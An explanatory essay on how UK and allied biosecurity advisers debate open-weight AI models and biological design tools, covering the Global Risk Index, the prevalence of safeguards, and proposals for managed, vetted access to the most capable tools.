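# Biosecurity advice on open AI models in the UK and allied states

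## Open weights, biological tools and the bodies that advise on biological weapons

Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, or the toxins that organisms make, to do harm. An international treaty, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, has prohibited them since 1975. Terrorists who tried to make them have mostly failed, in large part because the work takes knowledge and laboratory skill that few people have. Since 2023, biosecurity advisers in the UK and allied countries have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) weakens that protection, and how much it matters that developers publish many AI models for anyone to download.

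The advisers differ mainly over what to restrict. Some would restrict nothing until government has measured the risk. Others would limit who can use the most capable models, keep hazardous data out of training, or leave the models unrestricted and check orders for synthetic DNA instead. They all use a few terms that people outside the field tend to use loosely.

### Open weights

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which hold what the model has learned. Training adjusts the weights using large amounts of data until the model does its job well. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it.

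People often call such a model "open source", which confuses the weights with the code, the training data and access through a service. The code is the set of instructions for running or training the model, and someone who has the code without the weights still has to pay for the training. Only a few companies can afford this for the largest language models, but leading biological tools cost relatively little to develop, as Halstead points out in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an essay for the think tank GovAI. The training data is the material the model learned from, and a developer can publish the weights while keeping the data private, or the reverse. Most people use ChatGPT or Claude through a service, free or paid. The weights of these closed models stay on the company's computers, and the customer sends a question and gets an answer back.

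A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. It can take down the download page or change the licence, but existing copies will keep working. If a tester finds a dangerous ability a year after release, a company that runs its model as a service can block the ability the same day, close the accounts of people who abused it, or withdraw the model. A company that published its weights can release a safer version, but anyone with bad intentions can keep using the old one.

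Developers also lose control over safeguards when they release a model's weights. They train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and they run filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. The filters run on the company's servers, so anyone who downloads the model can use it without them. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can undo them. Halstead judges that people can easily and cheaply remove the safeguards from almost any openly released model.

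Closed models have weak safeguards too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has examined, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The report's examples, Claude and Google's Gemini, are closed language models. But the developer of a closed model can repair a gap after someone reports it.

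### Language models and biological tools

Language models, such as those behind chatbots, are general-purpose AI models that learn mainly from text. Biological tools are specialised models that learn from biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. Some propose new proteins, and others predict something about an existing protein, such as the shape it folds into. Some authors call these tools "biological design tools" or "biological AI models".

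Most later advisers use a distinction between language models and biological tools that goes back to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023). Jonas Sandbrink, a researcher at Oxford, argued that language models may allow more people to cause harm with biology, because they make existing knowledge easier to reach. He argued that biological tools may raise the worst harm that an already skilled group could cause, because they could make possible things that no expert can do now.

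Sandbrink's case about language models starts from the history of failed programmes. The chief scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological weapons, had a doctorate in virology, yet he misunderstood a basic fact about one of the agents he worked on. He later failed at a laboratory step despite having the written protocols. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can volunteer information the user did not know to ask for, and it can help work out why an experiment went wrong. Sandbrink thought this might have helped the cult, though he granted that the cult also failed for other reasons.

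AI assistants may not be able to supply all of what historians of weapons programmes call tacit knowledge, the part of a craft that people do not write down. Sandbrink expected them to do little to replace the feel for handling laboratory equipment. He thought a good assistant might supply two other kinds: the small adjustments that experienced researchers make but never publish, which someone could put into words, and knowledge scattered across several specialisms. He also worried that, largely regardless of how accurate its advice is, AI could make the work look achievable, so that more people try it and one of them succeeds.

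He acknowledged that his evidence was thin. In June 2023 he had questioned ChatGPT, a closed language model, and found its explanations clear. He also cited a one-hour exercise in which students without scientific training used language models to gather information relevant to a pandemic weapon. He did not say whether those models were open or closed, and he noted that the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet. He called the risks in his paper "still largely speculative".

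He was even more tentative about biological tools. In 2023 they could design only proteins with fairly simple, single functions, but he was concerned about how they might develop. Some biologists think that evolution limits how dangerous a natural pathogen can become, and a capable design tool might remove that limit. He thought terrorists were unlikely to attack with an agent designed this way, because few people have the motive and the design would take skill, time and money. He also thought governments might want biological weapons more if better design made them more predictable. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they did not store well and partly because they might harm its own troops.

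Without either kind of model, a small number of actors can cause large-scale harm. Language models alone would give more people that ability, and biological tools alone would increase the maximum harm that the few people able to use them could cause. The two effects multiply when both kinds of model are available, because more people could then cause that greater harm.

When Halstead wrote, shortly after the EU passed its AI Act, novices could not run biological tools. He attributed this to a lack of scientific knowledge and programming skill, and described how a general-purpose AI system might remove both obstacles by taking a request in plain language, picking a suitable tool, running it and explaining the result. He judged the systems of the time too immature to do this for a novice. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps with other software, can now operate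 some biological tools, and this blurs Sandbrink's distinction between language models and biological design tools. Sandbrink had partly anticipated this, suggesting that language models trained further on biological data might one day become the most powerful design tools.

A handful of technology companies make the leading language models and keep the strongest of them closed. Many research groups in many countries make biological tools, and Halstead reports that the vast majority of the best ones are open for anyone to download, since open publication is a strong norm in biomedical science. A restriction on open weights would therefore mostly stop open language models from catching up with closed ones, but it would require academics who make biological tools to give up their usual practice of publishing openly.

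An expert can test a chatbot by trying to get it to reveal dangerous information that experts already have. Testing a biological design tool in the same way might require creating a dangerous design that nobody had before, then doing a hazardous experiment to learn whether it works.

Sandbrink wrote that open release generally does most to speed further research and sometimes helps people understand the risks. He did not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights, but asked them and policymakers to gather the evidence that would show when the risks outweigh those benefits. He also noted that limiting a powerful capability to a few actors may entrench existing inequalities.

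### Uplift and dual-use

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with what they could do without it, for example with internet search alone. If someone can fix a leaking dishwasher in two hours with a search engine and in an hour and a half with a chatbot, the uplift is half an hour. A model that recites alarming facts about a disease gives no uplift if the user would have found them just as quickly in a textbook. Measuring uplift therefore requires two groups, one with the model and one without. The choice of comparison matters more as open models spread, because fewer people are truly without AI.

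Something is dual-use if it is useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. A lock-picking course is dual-use because locksmiths need it and burglars could use it. Much of biology is also dual-use, which is why the advisers argue so much about whether restrictions are proportionate. A rule that prevents misuse usually also hinders legitimate users, who are far more numerous.

### The 2023 Biological Security Strategy

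British advice on this subject usually refers to the *UK Biological Security Strategy*, which ministers published in June 2023, after the Covid-19 pandemic, to make the country resilient to biological threats by 2030. The strategy covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Its four pillars are to understand the risks, prevent them where possible, detect them early, and respond. Two goals under "prevent" bear on AI. Ministers gave the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) the goal of making the UK a world leader in responsible innovation. They gave the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a joint unit of the business, foreign and defence ministries, the goal of stopping states and other groups from developing or using biological weapons. A lead minister, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, oversees both and reports to Parliament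 every year.

The 2023 text has little on AI. In the chapter on responsible innovation, the government noted that AI had converged with the life sciences and was already in use for drug discovery and customised medicine. It warned that scientific advances bring "new, potentially extreme risks", that more people can now do high-risk research cheaply, and that someone could misuse DNA synthesis to build new pathogens. The chapter's remedies include guidance for researchers, attention to security in funding decisions, talks with journals about hazardous information, and possible incentives for DNA suppliers to check orders and customers. It has no proposal on who may publish or download an AI model. The only open release that the UK government discussed at length was a success, the protein-structure model AlphaFold from Google's DeepMind laboratory in London. DeepMind consulted over 30 experts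 on how to keep the risks low before it made the model openly available with a database of more than 200 million predicted structures.

British policy initially treated open release as a good thing, provided the developer took advice first. That was reasonable in June 2023, the year Sandbrink published his paper, and it left later advisers to raise the subject themselves. Halstead found that the UK still had no regulatory requirements aimed at biological tools when he wrote.

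The departments responsible have since changed. *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a government progress report of 14 July, still listed DSIT as the lead on responsible innovation. Within days a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had dissolved DSIT and merged it into the business ministry, according to *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Responsibility for AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, thought DSIT had made sense because it held related policy areas together. Its loss could matter for biological tools because one secretary of state used to be responsible for both the life sciences and AI, which is probably no longer the case.

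### Who gives the advice

Inside government, formal advice comes from scientists. The UK government says that, under the Strategy, a group of departmental chief scientific advisers convenes a board of outside experts from industry and academia to challenge the lead minister and the senior official in charge. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, assesses biological hazards and feeds the results into intelligence assessments. There is also a Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel of outside experts under Lord Vallance. Ministers set up all of these bodies and decide what to do with their advice.

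AISI is the adviser with the most direct view of AI models. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, when the technology secretary gave it a stronger focus on security threats. *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from the defence industry's trade association, ADS, listed chemical and biological weapons first among its examples of those threats. The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI had roughly 100 staff, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it also develops and tests safeguards. Its mission does not include licensing models or forbidding their release. Its influence comes from its closeness to government. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security,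 according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI has mostly tested general-purpose models, so its published work is more relevant to language models than to biological tools.

Much of the British thinking about biological tools has come from think tanks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI and biology and mainly advises the UK government. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose described its early method, which was to identify where AI could help at each stage of making a biological weapon and sort the tools by capability and maturity. They warned that without such work people might overstate the threat as easily as miss it. RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, does commissioned studies, largely for public bodies. It later worked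 with CLTR to produce the Global Risk Index, which rates biological tools by their potential for misuse.

CLTR's money comes largely from philanthropists who already worry about these risks. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker with programmes on AI risk and biosecurity, recommended £4 million over three years and offered to match other donations up to a further £3 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $2.8 million by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. Open Philanthropy also paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research, as he disclosed in his paper. Halstead thanked CLTR's Cassidy Nelson for comments on his draft. The advisers are a small circle with a shared funder, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among unconnected experts would. This does not show that the advice is wrong, and it is hard to see who else would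 have paid for the work so early.

Several foreign and international bodies appear in the same debates. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) works on safeguards for the life sciences, including safeguards on DNA orders. Piers Millett of IBBIS co-wrote the response to the 2023 Strategy with Rose, Nelson and colleagues, and the other co-authors included people from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Australia Group is a group of governments that coordinate export controls on materials and equipment with weapons uses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drafts shared principles for its member states, and the UK proposed the G7's working group on biological weapons. The Convention binds the states that have joined it but has no inspectorate to check on them.

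Think-tank advice has no formal standing in the UK. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) recommended that AISI add biological tools to its safety research and that UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, pay for work on technical safeguards. Neither body had to reply. Think tanks do have access to government, however. When ministers announced the first meeting of their Biosecurity Leadership Council, a forum for the biotechnology industry and outside experts, the government's press release included a comment from CLTR's Sophie Rose.

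## The view that government should first measure the risk of open biological tools

CLTR has advised the UK government to find out which biological tools are dangerous before it restricts any of them. It made the case in a 2024 policy paper, then worked with RAND Europe on the Global Risk Index, which rates leading biological tools by how far they could help someone make a weapon. Most of the tools in the highest band were free to download, which gave CLTR more reason to worry about open release. This also showed a weakness in measuring first, since nobody can recall a tool once its developer has published it.

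### From the weapon to the tool

Nelson and Rose traced the development of a weapon from the first malicious intention to deliberate release, focusing mainly on specialised tools for the life sciences. An attacker has to get through every step, so a tool that makes one step easier does not help someone stuck at another. If government knows which steps AI makes easier, it has a better idea of where to put checks.

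They also marked the uses with a high risk of misuse, so that government would know which abilities to watch first and could eventually adopt controls narrow enough to avoid restricting most research. Other experts can check this kind of analysis, because a claim that a certain type of tool helps at a certain step is specific enough to be proved wrong.

### The 2024 recommendations

Smith, Rose and colleagues recommended this approach to ministers in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. They thought the risks from biological tools were rising rapidly and that these tools would probably need different measures from chatbots. They wanted government to assess the risk regularly, fund research on safeguards and write guidelines for developers.

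For the assessment, officials would regularly review the scientific literature, including reports published outside academic journals, and consult experts. They would cover a broad range of biological tools rather than a few well-known ones. Smith and colleagues proposed that AISI do the work, led by DSIT, its parent department at the time. They expected the results to help government decide which standards should apply to which tools, and which research on reducing risk to fund first.

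The safeguards research would look for ways to build protection into the tools. A tool might block the output of harmful sequences, reject requests that involve pathogens with high pandemic potential, or limit some abilities to certain users. Smith and colleagues did not claim that any of this works yet, so they wanted AISI and UK Research and Innovation to fund the research.

Refusals and access limits offer little protection after open release. Leaving hazardous data out of training may not help for long either, according to *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Others can train the published model further on suitable data and recover the missing ability. The research CLTR asked for would therefore mostly help protect closed tools, unless someone finds a safeguard that still works after open release.

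The guidelines apply most directly to open release. Smith and colleagues wanted DSIT to write them to help stop developers from releasing risky models without suitable precautions. Developers would sign up voluntarily at first, while government looked into other ways to encourage them. A research group that signed up could still publish its weights, but it would have agreed to consider the risks first.

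Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that more than 100 people, many of them academics who build biological tools, had already signed a similar public commitment to evaluate their systems for safety and security concerns before release. The signatories did not define which abilities to test for, and nobody had agreed how to test for them, so a developer who wanted to keep the promise would not have known what to do. CLTR's plan to put the assessment before the guidelines makes sense here, because guidelines need details that only an assessment can supply.

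### Why CLTR did not ask for regulation

Smith and colleagues favoured waiting to regulate because they thought nobody understood the risks of biological tools, or how to reduce them, well enough to write rules with the right scope. They also noted that scientists use these tools widely for beneficial work, and did not want government to hinder innovation unduly. The assessment and the guidelines would address present risks and prepare for later regulation.

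Deciding which biological tools to regulate is a serious difficulty. Governments could identify the riskiest language models by the computing power used to train them, because it strongly predicts what a chatbot can do. Halstead doubted that this would work for biological tools. Epoch AI later judged that a lack of good data holds back biological tools more than a lack of computing power does. It also found that the largest biological training runs still use about a hundredth of the computing power of the largest language models. A threshold set for chatbots would miss every biological tool, and a lower one might cover large harmless tools and miss small dangerous ones. Without a reliable threshold, someone has to examine what individual tools do.

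Evidence at the time also suggested that government could wait. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of published research on language models and biological tools, found no sign of an immediate risk from either and called for more rigorous studies. But few people had looked for a risk from biological tools, so the review was weaker evidence about them than about language models.

Model evaluations, which test what a model can do by giving it tasks, are the obvious way to gather more evidence. Smith and colleagues agreed that evaluations matter for language models, which AISI tests this way, but did not think they were yet a practical way to assess biological tools.

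Pannu and colleagues, a mainly American group of biosecurity and AI researchers, argue that the main obstacle to measuring risk is that someone may have to make a dangerous design to find out whether it works. The US government had asked researchers to avoid this with "peaceful proxy" tests, which use a harmless task similar enough to the dangerous one to be informative. In 2025, Pannu and colleagues knew of no published independent assessment of misuse risk for any model trained on biological sequences or structures. The best substitute they described reused an ordinary performance benchmark to check one genomic model.

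Critics could accept all of this and still object to measuring risk before acting, because if officials first learn about a tool from the paper that announces it, anyone can already download it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on the UK's approach to AI regulation, describes a stricter option in which government would also start by identifying the biological tools with the greatest potential for risk. It would then require developers to assess them and add safeguards, which could include giving unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. CLTR's 2024 paper did not include these requirements. How much that matters depends on how many dangerous tools developers publish while government is still measuring the risk, and the Global Risk Index was the first serious attempt to count them.

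### How the Global Risk Index works

RAND Europe and CLTR built the Index much as Smith and colleagues had proposed, from published literature and expert advice. Zakaria (2026) described six steps in *Global Risk Index*, a presentation for RAND Europe.

The team began by dividing biological tools into eight categories according to their task:

- designing viral vectors, which are viruses that carry genes into cells, for example in gene therapy
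- engineering proteins
- designing small molecules
- modifying genes and designing genomes
- predicting the properties of pathogens
- modelling the immune system and designing vaccines
- predicting how pathogens and their hosts interact
- designing, simulating and automating experiments.

In the second step they searched the literature and asked experts for suggestions, which gave them 1,131 tools from 76 countries. In the third they cut these to 57 finalists, aiming for frontier tools that together covered a range of tasks, model types and abilities relevant to misuse.

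In the fourth step, the team surveyed the 57 tools as a group. They recorded when and where each tool came out and identified its place in the chain of weapon development, as Nelson and Rose had done for tools in general. The tools came from 24 countries, and most were less than 18 months old at the time of the research.

The team then scored each finalist separately for capability relevant to misuse, meaning what the tool can do that would help someone make a weapon. It also scored the tool's maturity and availability, meaning how developed it is and how easily someone can get it.

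Finally, the team combined the scores into a single composite and put each tool into one of three bands. Red means the team recommends action. Amber means someone should consider action, which RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes as a case for individual follow-up. The team saw no need for immediate action on the remaining tools. They designed the Index to pick out the tools that most need closer testing. A Red rating does not mean that anyone has misused the tool or that an experiment has shown it could cause harm, and it places no duty on the developer.

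Zakaria did not give the formula that turns the separate scores into a colour, and the choice of formula can change how tools rank. For example, the team might score two tools from one to three for capability and for availability. One gets three for capability but one for availability, because its developer keeps it closed. The other gets two for each. Adding the scores gives both tools four. Multiplying them gives the closed tool three and the other four, so the less capable tool ranks higher. Neither method is wrong, but someone who cares most about what a tool can do would prefer a different formula from someone who cares most about who can use it.

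### What the ratings can support

The team rated 13 of the 57 finalists Red (23%) and 15 Amber (26%). The share of Red tools among all 1,131 that the search found is probably well below 23%, because the team chose finalists that were advanced and covered a range of worrying abilities. The 13 Red tools are about 1% of that larger group, but the true share could be higher because the team did not score the rest.

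*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on that year's International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, reports that 8 of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. With so few tools, rating just one differently would have moved the figure by several percentage points. The method may also have affected the result, because the team scored availability, and if open tools scored higher on it, they were more likely to be rated Red. To learn whether the most dangerous tools are more open than others, we would need the same percentage for all 57 tools.

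The plain count is still useful because it shows that anyone could already download eight of the tools the team rated as most needing attention. A policy of measuring before restricting came too late for those eight, since government cannot withdraw them whatever it decides after reading the Index. It can still learn what to expect from their successors and strengthen other defences against what these tools make easier.

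A rating based on published papers also has limits. Developers write papers to show that their tools work on the tasks they chose, and they rarely report how a tool performs on a harmful task. Assessors have to judge whether an ability shown on a harmless problem would carry over, and careful experts could disagree because the literature does not settle the question. Expert suggestions also helped determine which tools were on the list. Nobody can measure uplift by reading papers, because a very capable tool might still add little for someone who already has good laboratory methods.

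Outsiders cannot check the ratings because the published Index does not name the finalists. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues noted this in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* when they tried to build on the Index. The names are probably withheld because a public list of Red tools, most of them free to download, would show an attacker where to start. Epoch AI similarly shows the details of safeguards in its own database only to people with a legitimate interest. I think withholding the names is the right choice, but it means that independent biologists cannot challenge a rating that looks wrong, and a developer who reads only the public version cannot tell whether the team rated their tool Red.

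### The figure of 3% with safeguards

People who quote the Index often add that only 3% of 375 biological tools have any safeguard. The three figures do not describe the same tools, but readers of the Virginia commentary could easily assume they do because it gives them together.

The 3% appears to come from an earlier Epoch AI database. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov reported that fewer than 3% of its models had any safeguard. The database then held just over 360 models, so about ten had one. The figure of 375 is probably a slightly later count of the same database. Villalobos and Atanasov counted risk evaluations as safeguards, along with filtered training data, refusals and access controls. An evaluation may persuade a developer not to publish a tool, but it does not stop anyone from misusing a published one. They also found that the most capable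 models, such as AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. Counting every model equally therefore understates how well the strongest tools are protected.

Epoch AI's larger 2026 survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. It found that 3.2% had a documented safeguard, which is similar to the old figure. More than half of these protected models were leading language models such as GPT-5.2, which the survey included because people also use them for biology. Safeguards were present in 95% of the leading language models but only 1.4% of the other models, which are mostly biological tools. That 1.4% is about 17 models, judging by the survey's percentages. Most of the 17 had extra training to make them safer, about a third were trained without dangerous data, and only about one filtered requests and answers while in use.

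The true figure could be somewhat higher than 1.4%. Epoch AI used language models to read the papers and told them to record a safeguard only if the paper described a concrete measure. Staff then checked every biological model with a reported safeguard, but did not check most of those without one. This removed safeguards recorded in error but could leave out ones the language models missed. A condition in a download licence would also not count unless the paper mentioned it.

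Epoch AI found open weights for about 23% of the models it surveyed, which seems to conflict with Halstead's report that the vast majority of the best biological tools are open. But Epoch AI counted a model as having open weights only if its paper explicitly said so, and its sample includes many minor models. It also found that 58% of models came with public code for running them. The 23% figure therefore probably underestimates the share of tools that people can freely use.

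The survey is not independent confirmation of the Index. Epoch AI adapted the survey's categories from the Index, and collaborators at RAND Europe and CLTR supplied the first version of the search terms. Sentinel Bio, a grant-maker that works on biosecurity, paid for the survey. But a count of documented safeguards is hard to bias by much, and even if Epoch AI missed two out of three safeguards, more than 95% of biological tools would still have none.

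### Other ways to score risk

Pannu and colleagues would start from abilities instead of tools. Scientists and officials in the United States had already spent years identifying which kinds of laboratory research deserve special oversight, and Pannu and colleagues wrote an AI counterpart for each. They argued against the more familiar method of listing dangerous pathogens. A list is easy to follow and works well for controlling physical samples, but modern biotechnology combines parts of many organisms. A new threat might not contain anything on the list, and officials who rely on the list might stop looking for such threats.

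They would give priority to abilities that could lead to a pandemic, because an agent that does not spread from person to person can do only limited damage. They admitted that most of the abilities on their list were still prospective. When they wrote, only one of their examples had been fully achieved and confirmed by experiment.

Pannu and colleagues also wanted to test earlier than the Index does. Before release, developers would evaluate a model against thresholds agreed in advance, each with a set response, such as leaving data out of training, limiting access, or sending the model to government for a review of its risks and benefits. This would catch a dangerous tool before anyone could download it, but it depends on evaluations that Pannu and colleagues acknowledge do not yet exist in a standard form for biological tools. RAND Europe and CLTR could build the Index straight away because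 it needs only published papers, but this also means it mainly covers tools that have already been released.

In February 2026 RAND published another scoring method, according to Think Tank Weekly's *Developing a risk scoring tool*. It has one scale for the severity of the biological change that a tool makes possible and another for the skill a user needs. The Index counts a free tool's availability towards its danger, even if only a specialist can operate it, whereas the skill required would make the same tool less dangerous on RAND's scales. The two methods could therefore rate many academic tools differently, since these are typically free and hard to use.

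AI agents could change those scores even if the tool stays the same. Zakaria, like Halstead, warned that general-purpose AI could lower the barriers to misusing biological tools. Richard Moulange, who manages AI and biosecurity policy at CLTR, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects agents to use a whole set of these tools for a single question within the next few years. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also focuses on tools that agents might use for design and engineering, and mostly leaves out those for analysis or quality control.

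Rating tools one at a time misses the risk of combining them, since two tools that seem harmless separately might be worrying together. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, lets the rating depend on circumstances. It puts protein design in a moderate tier but treats it as a leading concern when the user can also get the designs made. This approach is more realistic but harder to use in a regulation, because a developer who publishes a tool does not know what its users will combine it with.

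### The Risk Index Observatory

Most of the leading tools in the field were new when the Index was compiled, so it was bound to go out of date quickly. RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which would update the ratings continuously. Automated searches would look for new biological tools, a specialised language model would do a first screening based on their technical descriptions, and experts would review the ones that seemed important. A public website would have summaries and charts, but only trusted governments would receive the detailed assessments.

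RAND also plans a calculator for developers. A research group would enter its model's features and release plans, and would get a risk estimate and suggested voluntary safeguards. This could make CLTR's proposed guidelines much easier to follow, because a biologist with no security training could use it before publishing. But the estimate would depend on honest answers, and a group that badly wanted to publish might adjust its answers until the result looked acceptable. RAND has said that the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate.

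The observatory should shorten the delay between a tool's release and its rating, but it will still work mainly from published descriptions, so it cannot fill the gap in direct testing. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, an essay that mentions the observatory among other efforts, argues that the field lacks basic measurements of what biological models can do and how quickly their capabilities are changing.

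### Whether CLTR now asks for more

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has not announced a change of position on open release. Its news page had no statement on the subject between April 2025 and October 2026, but this is weak evidence because the page is mostly job adverts and does not mention the Index either.

The recommendations that came with the Index go further than the 2024 paper in one respect. Smith and colleagues thought evaluations impractical for biological tools, but Zakaria's recommendations include urgent deeper assessment of the priority tools through evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results. These views are compatible, because testing 13 tools thoroughly is much easier than testing a thousand. Zakaria also called for international coordination and for investment in safeguards and oversight, and did not propose stopping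 developers from publishing weights.

CLTR's staff have become more worried since 2024. In a 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Moulange said he was "deeply worried" by an experiment in which researchers used open-weight biological tools to produce designs that DNA suppliers' screening failed to catch. The researchers did not physically make the designs, so the evidence that they would have worked comes from other software. Moulange also complained that many biosecurity experts had not heard of the best recent tests of language models, and feared that governments were getting poor advice as a result. If he is right, better measurement will not be enough on its own, because ministers' advisers also have to read the results.

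RAND, the parent of CLTR's partner on the Index, has gone beyond measurement. In August 2026 it proposed nine safeguards against AI-enabled biological attacks, including protection for biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Some of those tools and datasets have also contributed to recent medical advances, so RAND was asking for restrictions on the kind of research that CLTR had wanted government to leave alone until it knew more.

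## The view that the most capable models should go only to vetted users

Eight of the tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red were already free to download at the time. Some advisers think developers could avoid this by deciding before release who can have a model, and by holding back the most capable ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has the most detailed plan for biological tools. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has a similar proposal for advanced general-purpose models, mostly language models.

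### The argument for withholding some models

The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights.
2. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. Some models, now or soon, could help someone do very great harm.

So developers should not publish those models in full.

The premise about recall is the least controversial. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has little chance of enforcing it. *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), gives the example of Meta, whose licence for its open-weight language models ruled out military use. People allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway.

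Safeguards are no more reliable after release. Users of open-weight language models can even weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model further for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the damage. Users of biological tools could remove protections such as watermarks on the tools' designs and screening of requests. Researchers are trying to build protections that survive modification, for example by encrypting the weights so that only authorised users can change them. Özcan and colleagues think this work is promising but at an early stage. If it succeeds, the argument for withholding models gets much weaker, because developers could publish the weights and still rely on the safeguards.

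The argument depends mostly on the premise about harm, since nobody can recall a harmless model either. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that NTI held at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, in which 14 senior people from several countries worked through a fictional attack by extremists who had used biological tools. In the scenario, the attack killed 60 million people. The participants found it plausible and wanted action soon to prevent it, but they also warned against placing undue limits on science. The organisers wrote the scenario, and the death toll came from a model that consultants had made for the exercise. The exercise therefore shows that 14 well-informed people thought such an attack could happen, but not how likely it is.

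The conclusion also requires a rule for deciding which models are dangerous enough to withhold. CLTR thought in 2024 that nobody understood the risks of biological tools well enough to write such a rule. Özcan and colleagues argue that, for general-purpose models, waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. I find this persuasive for the few most capable models, where a wrong decision to publish would do the most damage, but much less so for ordinary models, where a mistaken restriction hinders scientists and probably protects nobody. NTI and the Centre for Future Generations both expect most models to stay open or nearly so.

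### Managed access to biological tools

NTI has worked towards managed access for several years. Its earlier report by Carter and Wheeler, *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, described a range of options between open and closed access and suggested that someone write a framework for choosing among them. Carter and Butchello (2026) did so in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, after six case studies, interviews with 15 more experts and a workshop in September 2025. They consulted staff of CLTR and RAND Europe, among others. Sentinel Bio, which also funded Epoch AI's survey, paid for the work.

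A developer can withhold a model's code, training data or weights. Publishing only the code lets other researchers see how the method works, which may be enough for a journal. Publishing both the code and the data lets anyone with enough computing power train an equivalent model. Withholding the weights then does little to restrict access to biological tools, which are mostly cheap to train.

A developer can also keep the whole model and let people use it through its own service or a hosting platform, as companies do with closed chatbots. Carter and Butchello would vet these users less strictly, because the host can see what they do. Using a hosted tool would require the same checks as downloading a tool one risk level lower.

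| Risk level of the tool | Who can download the full model | Who can use it on a host's computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

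The developer or the platform does the vetting. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user must pass an automated check of an email address or phone number and show a link to an institution or group with a proper interest in biological tools. To show a reason for access, the user must also have a phone or video call or present government identification, and give some evidence of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications or a job at a relevant company. For a specific project, the developer checks grant documents or the institution's support for the work, or talks to someone else there who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from those DNA suppliers make on customers. Even the strictest are lighter than what suppliers often ask of customers ordering hazardous DNA.

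The host also keeps a log, and even simple monitoring of the number and pattern of a user's requests can show unusual use. Heavy users might have to pass more checks. The host can also screen requests and flag any that ask a general-purpose design tool for something involving a high-risk pathogen. Staff can then contact the user, or the system can refuse to answer. A few of the experts suggested passing some cases to law enforcement. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many of these methods are underdeveloped and need investment to catch real risks without getting in the way of ordinary research.

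None of this monitoring works on a downloaded copy, so developers have to rely more on the licence. A user who downloads a Level 2 tool could share it only with people who would pass the same checks, and a user with a Level 3 or 4 tool could not share it at all. Carter and Butchello suggest a signed agreement for these tools, because people click through terms without reading them. Developers could also let approved users work with the weights on a protected system that prevents copying, which would be much harder to get around than a signed agreement.

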